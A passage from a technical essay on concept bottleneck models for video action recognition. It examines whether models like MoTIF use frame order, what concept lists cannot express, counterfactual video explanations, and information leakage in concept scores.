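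On the artificial sequences, shuffling reduced MoTIF's accuracy almost to chance (20%). This shows that its attention and position code can use order when the concept scores contain a clear pattern.

Knab and colleagues designed the classes so that only order defines them, but the time-averaged model got 35.5% without using order, so the averages must still contain some information about the class. For instance, a U-shaped curve can have a lower average than an inverted one. MoTIF didn't use this information when its input was shuffled, because it had learned to rely on order. A model's accuracy on shuffled input can therefore be lower than the accuracy a model could achieve without order, and the drop of 66 points somewhat overstates how much order was needed.

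On the real videos, the drops are between 0.1 and 3.1 points. Knab and colleagues report that MoTIF beat the time-averaged model on Breakfast by 11 to 18 points, while shuffling lowered its score by about 2 points at most. Most of MoTIF's advantage over averaging must therefore come from something other than order, such as picking out the decisive windows.

The test also misses some use of motion, because it shuffles whole windows of 16 frames and preserves any movement that the encoder detects within each window. Short clips make this problem worse. A 48-frame clip has only three windows, so one in six random shuffles leaves them in their original order.

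### Does the task not need order, or does the model not use it?

If shuffling the frames causes only a small drop in accuracy, the videos may contain enough static cues that no classifier would need the order, or the order may be useful and this classifier fails to use it. Testing a second model on the same videos can distinguish these explanations, but a single model's accuracy before and after shuffling can't.

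*ORDO* tests video language models on TOMATO, a set of questions about movement in videos. Shuffling or reversing the frames lowered the accuracy of ordinary models by about 9 points. After training on examples that depend on frame order, the models were more accurate on normal videos, and the same changes lowered their accuracy by 24 to 30 points. On the altered videos, they scored within 2.3 points of the models without this training. The extra accuracy therefore came almost entirely from frame order, which the original models made little use of even though it would have helped answer the questions.

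Different kinds of model show the same contrast on videos of emotional expressions. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling the frames slightly raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score on one dataset, from 0.245 to 0.251, while the scores of vision-only networks fell sharply. Unfamiliar jumps between frames may explain part of that fall, but it still suggests that the order of the frames contains useful information that the language models don't use.

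For MoTIF on UCF101, the first explanation is more likely, because the time-averaged bottleneck with the largest Perception Encoder already reaches 97.5%, so using order could improve accuracy only slightly. On Something-Something V2, the second explanation probably accounts for much of the result. Many of the dataset's classes differ only in direction, I3D lost most of its score when the videos were played backwards, and VideoMAE V2 is far more accurate than MoTIF. But reversing a video is different from shuffling its windows, and VideoMAE V2 could be more accurate for reasons other than order.

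Running a strong video model, such as VideoMAE V2 or V-JEPA 2.1 with a trained probe, on the same clips with the same windows shuffled would show whether MoTIF fails to use the order of the windows. If the strong model loses 20 points of accuracy where MoTIF loses 3, the order matters and MoTIF fails to use it. If it also loses about 3, the order matters little, and MoTIF's deficit must have another cause. Alrasheed and colleagues ran a similar test on their four encoders. All four kept moderate accuracy when whole segments changed places, but lost it when the frames were interleaved. This suggests that much of the useful order on Something-Something is within short stretches, which MoTIF's test leaves intact.

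A third model, the more accurate version of MoTIF whose attention mixes the concepts, would help locate the fault. If shuffling reduced that version's accuracy much more than the original's, the concept scores would contain usable information about order that MoTIF loses by processing each concept separately. If both versions lost about 3 points while the strong video model lost 20, that information was probably missing from the concept scores. A phrase like "push the cup" can score the same in every window whether the cup moves left or right, and then no temporal module could recover the direction from the scores.

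## What about events can a list of concepts not express?

The concept "push the cup" doesn't specify which way the cup moves, but we can add "push the cup to the left" to the concept bank. Events are harder to capture when they depend on how two things are related, on which of several similar objects moved, or on an effect that never happens. A suitable concept for such an event may not be possible, and the model may not be able to combine the concept scores in the way the event requires.

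### Five kinds of event

Opening is a change of state, so a score for "open" that starts low and ends high is enough to describe the Something-Something V2 class "opening something". *Precondition and Effect Reasoning for Action Recognition* (2021) describes all 174 classes this way, using 60 labels for the state before the action and 88 for the state after it. For example, "opening something" goes from closed to open, and "closing something" does the reverse.

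The concept "open" itself is the harder part. Goyal and colleagues point out that opening a door looks nothing like opening a zipper, a bag or a mouth, although in each case parts move aside and reveal what is behind them. A predictor that learned "open" mostly from doors may fail to recognize a bag being opened. The degree of change can matter too. Given a clip of "tearing something into two pieces", MoTIF predicted "tearing something just a little bit". Its main concepts were the paper and hand movements such as "crumple", which don't indicate how many pieces were left. A score for "two separate pieces" at the end of the clip would have helped.

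Limping is a manner of walking. Something-Something's labels mostly describe what happens to objects, and the closest they come to describing manner is poking something "so lightly that it does not or almost does not move", which defines the manner by its effect. A person who limps keeps one foot down longer than the other. If a concept bank has "left foot on the ground" and "right foot on the ground", a model can easily compute that difference from their scores over time. But at 30 frames a second, one of MoTIF's 16-frame windows lasts about half a second, roughly as long as a step, so much of the difference would be lost within a window. If the bank contained "limping" instead, the encoder would have to recognise the limp, and the explanation would omit the difference in timing that makes it a limp.

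"Putting something onto something" depends on a relation between objects. The scores for "hand", "cup" and "table" can look much the same whether someone puts a cup on a table, slides it along or lifts it off, so the bank needs a concept for the relation, such as "cup on table". Goyal and colleagues estimate that the first version of the dataset contains at least a few thousand different objects. With 2,000 objects, "on" alone gives almost four million pairs, because "book on cup" and "cup on book" are separate concepts. One general concept, "an object on top of another", would avoid this and may be enough for the label, which doesn't name the objects either. However, if a plate is already on the table, the score for that concept is high from the start and may hardly change when someone adds the cup.

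A list of concepts cannot express an object's identity through time. If two of three identical cups swap places, every position holds a cup before and after, so even concepts like "cup on the left" score the same as if the cups had not moved. To tell the cups apart, a model has to track each one from frame to frame. Kowal and colleagues found features in trained networks that track single objects, so the networks may contain this information, but no phrase distinguishes one of three identical cups from the others. Something-Something V2 doesn't appear to have a class that depends on telling identical objects apart, although Goyal and colleagues mention the continued existence of hidden objects among the things networks could learn from video.

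Pretence combines a movement with a missing effect. In "pretending to scoop something up with something", the hand and spoon move as if scooping, but the spoon stays empty. Goyal and colleagues included such classes so that a network would have to use information about the object and couldn't rely on the position of the hand. Comparing the states before and after isn't enough to recognize pretence, because a door stays open both when someone pretends to close it and when no one touches it.

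Separate concept scores can express pretence if a concept can count against a class. For pretend scooping, the model could give "scooping movement" a positive weight and "food on the spoon" a negative one. Knab and colleagues allow negative weights in MoTIF only on Something-Something V2, because that dataset's finer distinctions require them. But the absence of an effect is hard to score. A low value for "food on the spoon" may mean that the spoon is empty, that a hand hides it, or that the encoder failed to detect the food.

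People also pretend in different ways. *Human-like Relational Models for Activity Recognition in Video* (2021) reports that some crowd workers who pretended to take something out of something took the object out and returned it, while others only passed a hand over it, once or several times. In every case the object was still there at the end. The paper's model, based on relations between hands and objects, clearly separated "putting something next to something" from its pretended version. A convolutional network given the same bounding boxes often confused the two, even though the boxes contained the positions needed to tell them apart.

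Recent encoders do carry information about pretence. Alrasheed and colleagues tested four encoders on 1,992 clips from the 22 pretending classes. They separated the classes that depend on small details, such as an empty grasp or a liquid that doesn't flow, from those with coarser clues. The V-JEPA encoders beat VideoMAEv2 on both groups, with a larger lead on the classes that depend on small details. They interpret this as a sign of sensitivity to physical contact. They also suggest that people may exaggerate their movements when they pretend, and an encoder could detect the exaggeration instead.

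MoTIF made the opposite error on one clip, labelling real scooping as pretended scooping. Knab and colleagues corrected the label by setting the score for "pouring" to zero in the first window. This shows which score decided the label, but not that the model detected whether anything was on the spoon.

### What separate time courses can add up to

Even with perfect concept scores, the way a model combines them limits what it can express. Suppose it processes each concept's time course separately and adds the results:

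S = f_A(z_A) + f_B(z_B)

Here z_A and z_B are the lists of scores for concepts A and B in all windows, and f_A and f_B can be any functions.

Such a sum can represent order. If A and B each occur once, at times t_A and t_B, let f_A return −t_A and f_B return t_B. Then

S = t_B − t_A

which is positive exactly when A comes first. If a hand touches the handle in window 2 and the door is open in window 5, S is 3. In the opposite order, it is −3.

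But the sum can't represent "A and B at the same time". Let A be "hand touches cup" and B be "cup moves". Someone is probably moving the cup if A and B coincide, and something else is if they don't. With two windows, there are four cases. The values of f_A when A occurs in window 1 or 2 are a₁ and a₂, and the corresponding values of f_B for B are b₁ and b₂.

| | B in window 1 | B in window 2 |
|---|---|---|
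| A in window 1 | a₁ + b₁ (together) | a₁ + b₂ (apart) |
| A in window 2 | a₂ + b₁ (apart) | a₂ + b₂ (together) |

We need a threshold θ with both "together" scores above it and both "apart" scores at or below it. The two "together" scores would add up to more than 2θ, and the two "apart" scores to at most 2θ. But both pairs have the same total, a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so no choice of functions works. The same argument with three windows rules out "B exactly one window after A".

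The result doesn't hold if A always happens in window 1, because the timing of B then determines the answer. Scoring two classes separately doesn't help, because the difference between two such sums is another sum of the same kind. With three classes, the model can succeed if "together" has a constant score of 0, "A first" has the score t_B − t_A − 0.5, and "B first" has the score t_A − t_B − 0.5. The highest score is then correct in all four cases. This requires a dataset that labels the two orders separately, and few do.

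MoTIF avoids the problem in another way, because it adds the concepts within each window before it pools the windows with log-sum-exp. Suppose A and B each contribute 2 in the window where they occur and 0 elsewhere, with τ = 1. Then

together: ln(e⁴ + e⁰) = 4.02

apart: ln(e² + e²) = 2.69

A threshold of 3 separates the cases. The exponential turns the sum within a window into a product, so when two concepts occur in the same window, each increases the other's effect.

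This works only within one window. If the hand touches the cup at the end of window 3 and the cup moves at the start of window 4, the pair gets the lower score. Before this step, MoTIF's attention also spreads each concept's score over the windows, which can make it unclear whether two concepts occurred together. Even if they did, that doesn't establish a relation between them, since the hand may touch one cup while another moves.

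The explanation doesn't show the effect either. A and B contribute 1.96 each to the video by MoTIF's formula when they coincide, and 1 each when they don't. A reader would see two stronger concepts but couldn't tell that their timing made them stronger.

### Separate or mixed concepts

A model can represent relations across windows if its attention mixes the concepts. Mixing them improved on the original MoTIF by up to 10.1 points on Something-Something V2.

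But after mixing, the concept names no longer match the values they label. For the "shoot bow" clip mentioned earlier, the original's strongest concept was "bow". With mixing, the strongest were "frown", at 4.796, and "face", at 1.282, and all the others were below 0.01. The value in the "frown" position now depends on every concept in the bank, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that anyone frowned.

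Knab and colleagues then used a language model to compare the two kinds of explanation, without indicating which version each came from. In 400 trials where both versions had predicted the same class, the language model rated the separate concepts better 67.3% of the time and the mixed ones better 17.3% of the time, with ties in the rest. With this many trials, the difference can't plausibly be due to chance.

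The judge's preference can show that one list of concepts looks like a better reason for the label, but not that the list is faithful, because the judge has no access to the network's computation. The judge may even favor circular explanations, since "pour" fits the label "pouring" better than any other word does. Requiring both versions to predict the same class makes the comparison fair in one respect, but it excludes the clips that only the mixed version gets right, where we would most like to know what mixing adds.

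The gain of 10.1 points doesn't prove that the mixed model uses relations, either. Mixing adds many learned weights, and the model can use the concept scores as ordinary numbers, regardless of what the concepts mean. To test whether relations explain the gain, one could keep the concepts separate and add named pairs, such as "hand touches cup and cup moves", each scored as the product of its two concept scores in a window. A bank of 284 concepts gives 40,186 pairs, so the classifier would need a strong penalty to keep the explanations short. If the pairs recovered most of the gain, we would know that the model without mixing had been missing relations that people can name.

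### When a concept repeats the class

A concept bank can also contain a relation or an event as a single concept, but that concept may only repeat the class. If the concept "pouring" explains the class "pouring", the explanation may still show when the pouring happened, but not what made the encoder recognise it as pouring.

Pretended actions show the problem most clearly. The concept bank that GPT-5 wrote for Something-Something V2 includes "pretend to open" and "pretend to close". The dataset has classes for pretending to open and to close something, and *Punching Bag vs. Punching Person* (2025) lists them in full. An explanation that uses these concepts doesn't show what the movement was or that the object didn't open or close. The bank also includes "pretend to fire gun" and "pretend to play piano", which seem to have little to do with the dataset.

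Knab and colleagues filter out concepts whose text vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of a class name. Before filtering, with the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32 on HMDB51, the top concept resembled some class name in 90.3% of explanations, but it resembled the name of the predicted class in only 59%, as mentioned earlier. So in about 31% of explanations, the top concept resembled the name of a different class, as if "drink" were the main reason for predicting "pour".

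A fixed threshold of 0.85 isn't equally strict for every encoder. When Knab and colleagues removed near-duplicate concepts from the Breakfast bank at a threshold of 0.7, only 11 were left with ViT-B/32 and 24 with RN/50, another CLIP encoder. Both encoders must therefore place most of these phrases fairly close to at least one other phrase, whatever they mean, and ViT-B/32 places them closer together. This may partly explain why the top Breakfast concept resembled a class name in 65.5% of explanations with ViT-B/32 but 27.5% with RN/50.

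Similar wording is also an imperfect sign of circularity. A visible pancake is good evidence for the Breakfast class "pancake", yet the filter would remove that concept. "Liquid runs from a jug into a glass" might pass the filter, even though it completely describes pouring. I still find the second concept more useful, because a person can check the jug, the liquid and the glass separately. A better test would be whether a concept can score high on clips that don't belong to the class. "Liquid in the air", for example, should also score high on a spill. A concept that scores high only on clips of one class may add nothing to the label.

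Withholding the class name from the vision-language model that proposes the concepts would prevent the model from copying the name directly, but it could still predict the class from the clip.

### Verbs in vision-language encoders

All this assumes that the encoder can score a verb correctly. Knab and colleagues check this by comparing each window with the class names and choosing a class by a vote across the windows. This is called zero-shot classification because the encoder isn't trained on the dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent, with random guessing in the last row.

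| Encoder | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Breakfast | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 70.6 | 45.7 | 31.1 | 0.9 |
| Perception Encoder PE-G/14 | 74.6 | 60.7 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| Guessing | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.6 |

Many UCF101 classes are sports or instruments with characteristic objects, while Something-Something's class names describe what happens to unnamed objects. The last column probably exaggerates the weakness, since the word "something" gives the encoder nothing to match. Still, MoTIF reaches 40.4% on this dataset with scores from PE-G/14, so a video's similarities to many phrases must together carry far more information about its class than its similarity to the class name alone.

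The way these encoders are trained is a likely reason. An encoder learns to match a picture or video with its own caption and to reject the captions of others. Most of those other captions describe different objects, so the encoder can usually reject them without understanding the verb. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) therefore used a language model to generate opposites for 425,000 captions, for example turning "from left to right" into "from right to left". Swapping only the verb often wouldn't have been enough. Another language model checked a sample of 1,000 and accepted the verb as a true opposite in 98.9% of cases. Training with such pairs might also improve concept scores. One could test this by running MoTIF with the same encoder before and after the training and comparing its accuracy on opposite classes.

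Training an encoder on video with text doesn't guarantee that it will represent the direction of an action. When Alrasheed and colleagues reversed clips, VideoPrism, which was trained this way, changed its predictions more often than the other three encoders, but it had the smallest share of changes to the opposite action.

Video language models do better, though the results vary widely. *TempCloze* (2026) tests whether they can identify the missing middle of a video. On the part about the local order of events, proprietary models averaged 67.7% and open-source models 37.0%. One open-source model, Qwen3.5-397B, reached 78.2%, so not all open-source models share this weakness. But no open-source model got all three parts of the test right more than 35.8% of the time.

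Some correct answers may come from knowledge of how events usually go. *What Happens When* introduces VECTOR, a test in which models must put several events in the order they were shown. It is designed so that such knowledge doesn't help, and current models often do poorly on it. *RTime-QA* (2025) pairs questions about clips with questions about the same clips played in reverse, and all 20 models it evaluates are more accurate on the forward versions.

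Video language models use frame order to some extent. In *Causality Matters* (2025), reversing the frames clearly lowered performance, but reversing only the position codes lowered the probability of the correct answer by less than 2%. A video language model could therefore serve as a concept predictor and answer questions like "Does the cup end up on the table?" The concept bank could then include relations that are hard to capture by comparing a video with a short phrase. This would take much more computation, and the model's errors about order would affect the concept scores.

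### Showing a movement instead of naming it

Another response is to show some movements instead of naming them. DANCE does this with stick figures, and *Hierarchical Explanations for Video Action Recognition* (Gulshad, Long and van Noord) does it with pieces of real video. Its network, HIPE, compares parts of a clip with stored examples from the training videos, called prototypes, and bases its prediction on the similarities. A prototype can cover several frames, so it can show a short movement that nobody has described.

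HIPE also has prototypes for broader classes. When it misclassified a skiing clip as indoor rock climbing, it still correctly assigned the clip to strenuous sports. On UCF101, it classified 80.4% of the clips correctly, compared with 83.3% for the same kind of network without prototypes and 78.3% for a prototype model without the broader classes. But a viewer has to guess which property of the example mattered, as with a stick figure.

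Showing a difference makes this easier. *Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos* (2018) describes an early version of this idea that used words. The system explains why a clip belongs to one class and not another, such as pole vault and not long jump, by pointing to attributes and regions in the clip. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) instead generates a counterfactual video, a slightly changed version of the original that the classifier assigns to another class, so the viewer can compare the two and see what changed.

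Their method, BTTF, uses a network that generates a video from a first frame and a block of random numbers. With the first frame fixed, the random numbers determine everything that follows, so BTTF searches for suitable numbers in two stages:

1. It adjusts them until the generated video resembles the original.
2. It adjusts them further until the classifier predicts the target class.

In the second stage, it minimises

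L = −log p(target class) + λ L_style

The first term is small when the classifier is confident in the target class. The second term compares the colour statistics of the two videos frame by frame but ignores where the colours occur, so an object can move without a penalty.

Wang and colleagues first tested BTTF on synthetic videos of one shape moving up, down, left or right, using a classifier that was 100% accurate. Starting from a video of a shape moving down, BTTF produced videos of it moving left, up or right. The method can therefore change movement as well as appearance. These videos don't show whether the classifier relies on the direction of movement or only on the shape's final position, because both changed together.

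When BTTF searched for videos that a classifier of 60 human actions would label "kicking", the results showed someone stepping backwards and nobody kicking. Wang and colleagues checked the training videos and found many in which one person kicks and another moves back to dodge. A language model asked for concepts related to kicking would probably list legs, feet and balls but not "stepping back", which would then be missing from the concept bank. A heat map might highlight the person stepping back without showing that the direction of the step mattered.

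Stepping back can be enough for the classifier to choose the label "kicking", but this doesn't show that it would mislabel a real kick. The search can return any change that produces the label, and stepping back may have been easier to generate from the given first frame. Researchers could test the two movements separately, using real clips of people stepping back when nobody kicks and of people kicking when nobody dodges.

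Fixing the first frame also makes BTTF better suited to finding wrong movements than static cues. For example, a tennis court in that frame will normally stay in the video, so BTTF is unlikely to reveal that a classifier relies on the court.

Another risk is that the visible change didn't cause the new prediction. Classifiers can be sensitive to pixel patterns that people don't notice. On a classifier of facial expressions, a standard attack with such patterns changed the prediction every time and left the video almost identical to the original, with a structural similarity of 0.99. BTTF succeeded 99% of the time, with a similarity of 0.81. The attack scores better on both measures, although a viewer can learn nothing from its changes. A generated video could contain both a visible smile and a hidden pattern, and the pattern might be what caused the new prediction. Blurring the video slightly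 and classifying it again would be a useful check.

Wang and colleagues reduced this risk for the action classifier by training it to resist such attacks, which makes the result about kicking more credible. However, the classifier was right on only 54.2% of normal videos, so a more accurate one might not make the same mistake.

BTTF takes about two hours on a high-end graphics processor to produce a four-second video, and its generator needs extra training for each new kind of video. This is too slow to explain every prediction, but practical for a few suspicious classes. A person can watch the result, name the motion "stepping back", and add it to the concept bank. A predictor can then count how often the motion occurs with the label "kicking" in thousands of clips. The count is useful only if the predictor detects the step itself, rather than the presence of the second person who usually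 takes it.

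## Do concept scores mean what their names say?

Any concept score can go wrong in the same way as the predictor for "stepping back". Training optimizes the predictor to match its labels and the classifier to choose the right class, and a score can meet both objectives without responding to the concept it is named after.

### How a score of 0.5 can give away the class

Suppose a classifier has to tell kicking from throwing. The two classes are equally common, and a ball is visible in half the clips of each, so knowing whether there is a ball doesn't help. But suppose the "ball" predictor gives 0.51 for every clip of kicking and 0.49 for every clip of throwing. A person would read both scores as "uncertain", and to one decimal place both are 0.5. A linear classifier can still compute

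s = 1000 × (z_ball − 0.5)

which is 10 for kicking and −10 for throwing, and so classify every clip correctly. The explanation would give "ball" as the reason.

This is the simplest form of leakage. Most training methods penalise a weight as large as 1000, but that doesn't prevent leakage. If 100 concepts each differ by the same small amount between the classes, weights of 10 produce the same scores of 10 and −10, and no single weight looks suspicious.

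Leakage can also make a correct edit lead to a wrong prediction. If someone notices a ball in a clip of throwing and changes the ball score from 0.49 to 1, s rises to 500 and the classifier switches to "kicking".

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms. Let C_i be the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i the model's score for it, Y the class and I the mutual information. Then

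task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

In the example, the true label for "ball" gives no information about the class, but the score gives one bit, which is enough to tell the two classes apart. With inter-concept leakage, the score for "ball" would give more information about another concept, such as "foot", than the true label for "ball" does.

### How researchers found it

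In 2021, Margeloiu tested bottleneck models that graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays using just one of the ten clinical concepts from the study by Koh and colleagues. A predictor given the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to predict the grade from their own score for that concept alone, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. If the scores had contained only information about the concept, they should not have predicted the grade so much better than its true value did. With the tenth concept alone, the joint model's error was 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten.

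Margeloiu concluded that neither joint nor sequential training meets all the aims of a bottleneck model, and that independent training may be the only way to meet them. In sequential training, the concept predictor has no incentive to learn the class. The paper describes the sequential models' errors as similar to those with the true values, but they were slightly smaller for nine of the ten concepts and the same for the other.

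Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training can leak too. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed all 4s and 5s from the data. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no", so a classifier using the true values could only guess and be right 50% of the time. A classifier using the predicted concept probabilities was right 69% of the time.

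The probabilities differed because some digits look more like a 4 than others. They indicated where each picture lay among all the pictures, and odd and even digits tend to lie in different places. The direction in which the pictures vary most was enough alone to classify 86% of them correctly as odd or even, and the "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with that direction. The predictor had never received the odd and even labels, so it can't have learned to encode them, and the scores just happened to contain information that the classifier could use.

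Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether an extra, unlabelled unit would absorb the missing information. They made a dataset with three independent yes-or-no properties, where the class is "yes" if at least two of the properties are "yes". A classifier given only two of the properties reaches an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with concepts for just those two reached 0.999, because their scores also carried information about the third. Adding an unlabelled unit for the third property didn't help, since the unit didn't reliably represent it and the concept scores still carried extra information. So a hybrid model, which gives the classifier extra features next to the concepts, doesn't necessarily keep other information out of its concept scores.

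Making the scores uncorrelated didn't work either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x².

### Measures and remedies since then

High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives the example of a score for "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". This 2025 paper, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), measures leakage by training two linear classifiers, one on the true concept labels and one on the predicted scores. If gap_ℓ is the lead of the second classifier, in F1, when both use the first ℓ concepts, then

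LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

where k is the number of concepts and Z is a scaling constant. A value near 1 means heavy leakage.

In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate the extra information directly. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage, and found that the measure's stability depends on the classifier used for the estimate.

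A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model, training each one once. On its measure of task leakage, an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and a probabilistic one 0.108. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores didn't explain the decision.

The simplest remedy is to turn every score into 0 or 1 before it reaches the classifier. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised way to limit the information that passes through. With a threshold of 0.5, "ball" scores of 0.71 for kicking and 0.69 for throwing would both become 1, which would remove the leak. But scores of 0.51 and 0.49 would become 1 and 0, so the leak would remain. A large bank of binary concepts can still carry a lot of information,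 since 20 of them can distinguish about a million cases. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless binary concepts captured more about their digits than one might expect.

In independent training, the classifier learns from true concept labels, which are all 0 or 1, so it can't learn that a score of 0.51 means kicking. But if the concept bank lacks something the task needs, the classifier can't use it. In a test on bird photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga found that incomplete concept banks did more harm to models with less task leakage, including independently trained ones.

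### Is some leakage acceptable?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues from this that some leakage is benign. Without a concept for scales, for example, a model that classifies animals may be unable to recognise reptiles without leakage. In practice, concept banks are almost never complete, so a strict ban on leakage produces models too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes judging leakage by its effects. A model should classify well, predict its concepts well and classify better when someone corrects those predictions. To encourage this improvement, training should also minimise the classification error when all the concepts have their true values. That would rule out the harmful edit in the "ball" example, because a classifier that predicts "kicking" whenever the score is 1 would have a high error in this part of training.

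The argument applies strongly to video, where many events can't be expressed as a list of concepts. But a model can meet these conditions and still give misleading explanations. If the "ball" score also encodes the direction of a kick, the classifier may be accurate and respond sensibly to edits even though the explanation attributes the direction's effect to the ball.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete concept bank can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. An incomplete bank does leave out part of what determines the correct label, so it can't fully explain the task. The claim is less convincing about the model, because if a bottleneck without leakage misclassifies a reptile, a reader can still trace the error to the concepts it used.

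### Replacing the concepts with nonsense

A simple check is to replace the concept names with meaningless ones and retrain the model. If accuracy hardly changes, the original accuracy was not evidence that the names meant anything.

*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) gave an early reason to doubt that concept scores mean what their names say. It added random words to the class names given to CLIP and classified images about as well as with descriptions written by a GPT model. But the class names remained in the text, so CLIP still had something meaningful to match.

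Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) ran the check on actual bottlenecks in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. They replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", or with terms from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. Linear bottlenecks still correctly classified more than 85% of photographs from 100 classes.

The explanation is a short calculation. If x is the feature vector, W_c the matrix that computes the concept scores and W_f the matrix that computes the classes, then

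class scores = W_f (W_c x) = (W_f W_c) x = W x

Two successive linear steps are equivalent to a single one. With enough concepts, W_c preserves all the information in x, and W_f can learn to undo W_c. The model can then compute anything an ordinary linear classifier could, whatever the concepts are called. With only 30 concepts, W_c would discard most of x, and the choice of concepts would matter more.

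DANCE, the model with stick figures, has this structure because its concept layers and classifier are all linear. PCBEAR does too, and its largest bank has more concepts than the feature vector has numbers. But the penalty on DANCE's classifier weights limits how freely they can undo the first step, and accuracy on HAA-100 changed by 5.4 points when Lee and colleagues replaced phrases with poses. So the names, or at least the labels behind them, made some difference there. Training DANCE on randomly assigned pose labels would show how much.

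Tapli and colleagues propose a nonlinear step inside the concept predictor. With this step, replacing relevant concepts with random words lowered accuracy by about 25 points, which is a clear improvement. But their nonlinear models reach 82 to 85% accuracy with relevant concepts, so accuracy with random words must still have been well over 50%, compared with 1% for guessing.

They also propose a check before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, turn the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. The maximum is ln 100, or 4.61. Relevant concepts scored 3.66, Roman law concepts 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much smaller on a dataset of bird species, where relevant concepts scored 4.31 and random strings 4.55. A low value shows that the encoder responds selectively to a phrase, but not that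 the response is correct. A concept bank that merely repeats the class names would probably have very low entropy too.

MoTIF is not linear throughout, so the calculation doesn't apply to it exactly. But its scores are still similarities between a window and a text, and about 2,000 of them may preserve most of the window's vector. Knab and colleagues varied the source, number and type of the concepts but used only material meant to be meaningful. Even so, the list GPT-5 wrote for HMDB51 includes "from", "with" and "words". Nobody could say whether a window shows "with", but the encoder scores every window on all three words.

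They also had GPT-5 generate a concept list five times and found that the choice of list affected accuracy only moderately, which they interpret as robustness. But this also means that accuracy is little help in choosing among the different explanations that the five lists give for the same video. Retraining MoTIF with random phrases, a baseline that *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses for images, would show how much of MoTIF's accuracy depends on the names. The random list should be as long as the original, since longer lists tend to give higher accuracy.

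### What time adds

The score for a concept such as "ball" should depend on whether a ball is visible, but a video encoder receives several frames at once and can also respond to movement. In MoTIF, the Perception Encoder gets eight frames per window, which can contain much of a kick. Captions that describe kicks often mention balls, so the encoder may place any kick close to the text "ball", even when the ball has left the picture. The explanation would then list an object although the network responded to a movement. CLIP gets only one frame per window, so the movement itself can't raise the score, but a kicking posture can.

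A sequence of scores also has more room for leakage than a single score. An average Breakfast video has about 65 windows, so even one binary concept can form 2⁶⁵ different patterns over time. Some of this information is legitimate. A ball that disappears and returns every few windows may be a good sign of juggling, and the times at which it is visible are part of the truth about the ball. To separate this from leakage, one would have to compare the whole sequence of scores with the whole sequence of true labels:

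I(Ĉ_1, …, Ĉ_T; Y) > I(C_1, …, C_T; Y)

This comparison requires someone to label the concept in every window. Knab and colleagues write that they did not directly annotate whether their concepts were correctly assigned to windows, so the comparison isn't possible for MoTIF yet.

MoTIF's normalisation adds a smaller complication, because raising one concept's score slightly shifts all the others. It subtracts the window's average concept score from each score, then divides by the spread of the scores. The shifts average 0.14% of the original change, as mentioned earlier, but across 2,000 concepts, roughly the size of the Qwen 3 bank for Something-Something V2, they would add up to 2.8 times that change. Many may cancel out or belong to concepts with no weight for the class. Measuring the effect on the class score would show whether they matter.

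### What MoTIF's interventions establish

Knab and colleagues tested whether MoTIF depends on its concepts by setting parts of the bottleneck to zero. The table shows the percentage of predictions that stayed the same.

| Set to zero | Breakfast | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest concept, in all windows | 49.6 | 60.3 |
| The four strongest concepts, in all windows | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| Four random concepts, in all windows | 90.9 | 92.6 |
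| The four strongest single scores (one concept in one window) | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| The four strongest windows | 73.2 | 67.4 |
| Four random windows | 96.0 | 88.6 |

These results are much clearer than those of STCE's adding and removing tests. Four concepts out of a few hundred determine nearly every prediction on Breakfast, and the ranking identifies them. But deleting a concept from a single window rarely changes the predicted class, probably because other windows contain the same evidence.

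The 2.8% result is below chance. Breakfast has ten classes, so if the edited model guessed at random, about 10% of its predictions would stay the same. Fewer of MoTIF's predictions stay the same because the edit works against the original class. Its classifier weights can't be negative on Breakfast, so the four strongest concepts are the ones that added most to the predicted class. Removing them mainly lowers that class's score, and another class overtakes it. Random concepts are a weak comparison because the training penalty leaves many concepts with little or no weight. Four random concepts chosen from those that contribute to the predicted class would be a better comparison.

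In the second kind of intervention, Knab and colleagues tried to correct 30 misclassified videos from each of the two datasets, selecting videos for which the correct class was among the model's top five. Editing up to four concepts by hand in all windows corrected 80% of the Breakfast videos and 83% of the HMDB51 videos, while editing up to four single scores corrected only 20% and 30%. Breakfast has only ten classes, so the top-five condition is easy to meet there. People who know the correct answer can also look for edits that produce it, so these rates measure how easily people can steer the model, not how often they would improve its answers on new videos.

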